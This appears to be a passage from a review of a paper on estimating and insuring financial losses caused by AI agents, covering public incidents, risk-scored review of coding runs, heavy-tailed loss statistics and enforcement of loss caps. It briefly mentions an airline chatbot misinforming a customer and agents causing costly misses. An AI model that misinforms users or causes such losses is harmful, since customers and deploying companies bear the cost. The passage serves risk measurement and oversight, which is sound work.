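The paper compares its assumed losses with those from 31 public events, which range from $812, for an airline chatbot that misinformed a customer, to $2.3 billion, for a cyberattack on a healthcare payments company. These events show that the assumed losses are plausible, but most of the events did not involve AI agents. They also can't show how common each size of loss is, partly because small losses rarely become public.

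An expert review of 300 of the software's labels left 295 unchanged. The paper treats this as support for the labels, but not for the dollar amounts. The dollar amounts depend heavily on the customer, because average assets at risk range from $2,000 for read-only work to $250,000 for financial operations. The same model could therefore have very different values of m and q in two deployments, even if it behaved identically in both.

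On 1,000 real coding runs, choosing which runs to review by their risk scores lowered the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The original and reduced losses are both estimates from the same scoring rules, so the result is more useful for comparing review policies than for estimating how much money they would save.

An insurer can estimate its average loss well and still become insolvent. In the paper's simulations, premiums from a pricing formula without an adequate charge for extreme losses covered claims in at most 4.5% of periods. Adding a large charge for extreme losses raised the figure to 80%.

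A company's own losses can be just as hard to learn from. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where the chance of a loss above x units is 1/(1 + x)², the largest 1% of losses account for 19% of all damage. There is a 90% chance that the first ten misses include none of these losses, so a company that averages those ten misses will usually underestimate m. It will also have almost no information about q.

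The company can learn more from each miss by estimating what it *could* have cost, given the agent's permissions and the systems it could reach. If the company reliably enforces a $1 million cap on losses, it doesn't need to know whether the worst uncapped loss would be $10 million or $1 billion. If the cap might fail, the company still needs to know how often it fails for losses that large, but it can measure this with staged tests instead of waiting for a disaster.
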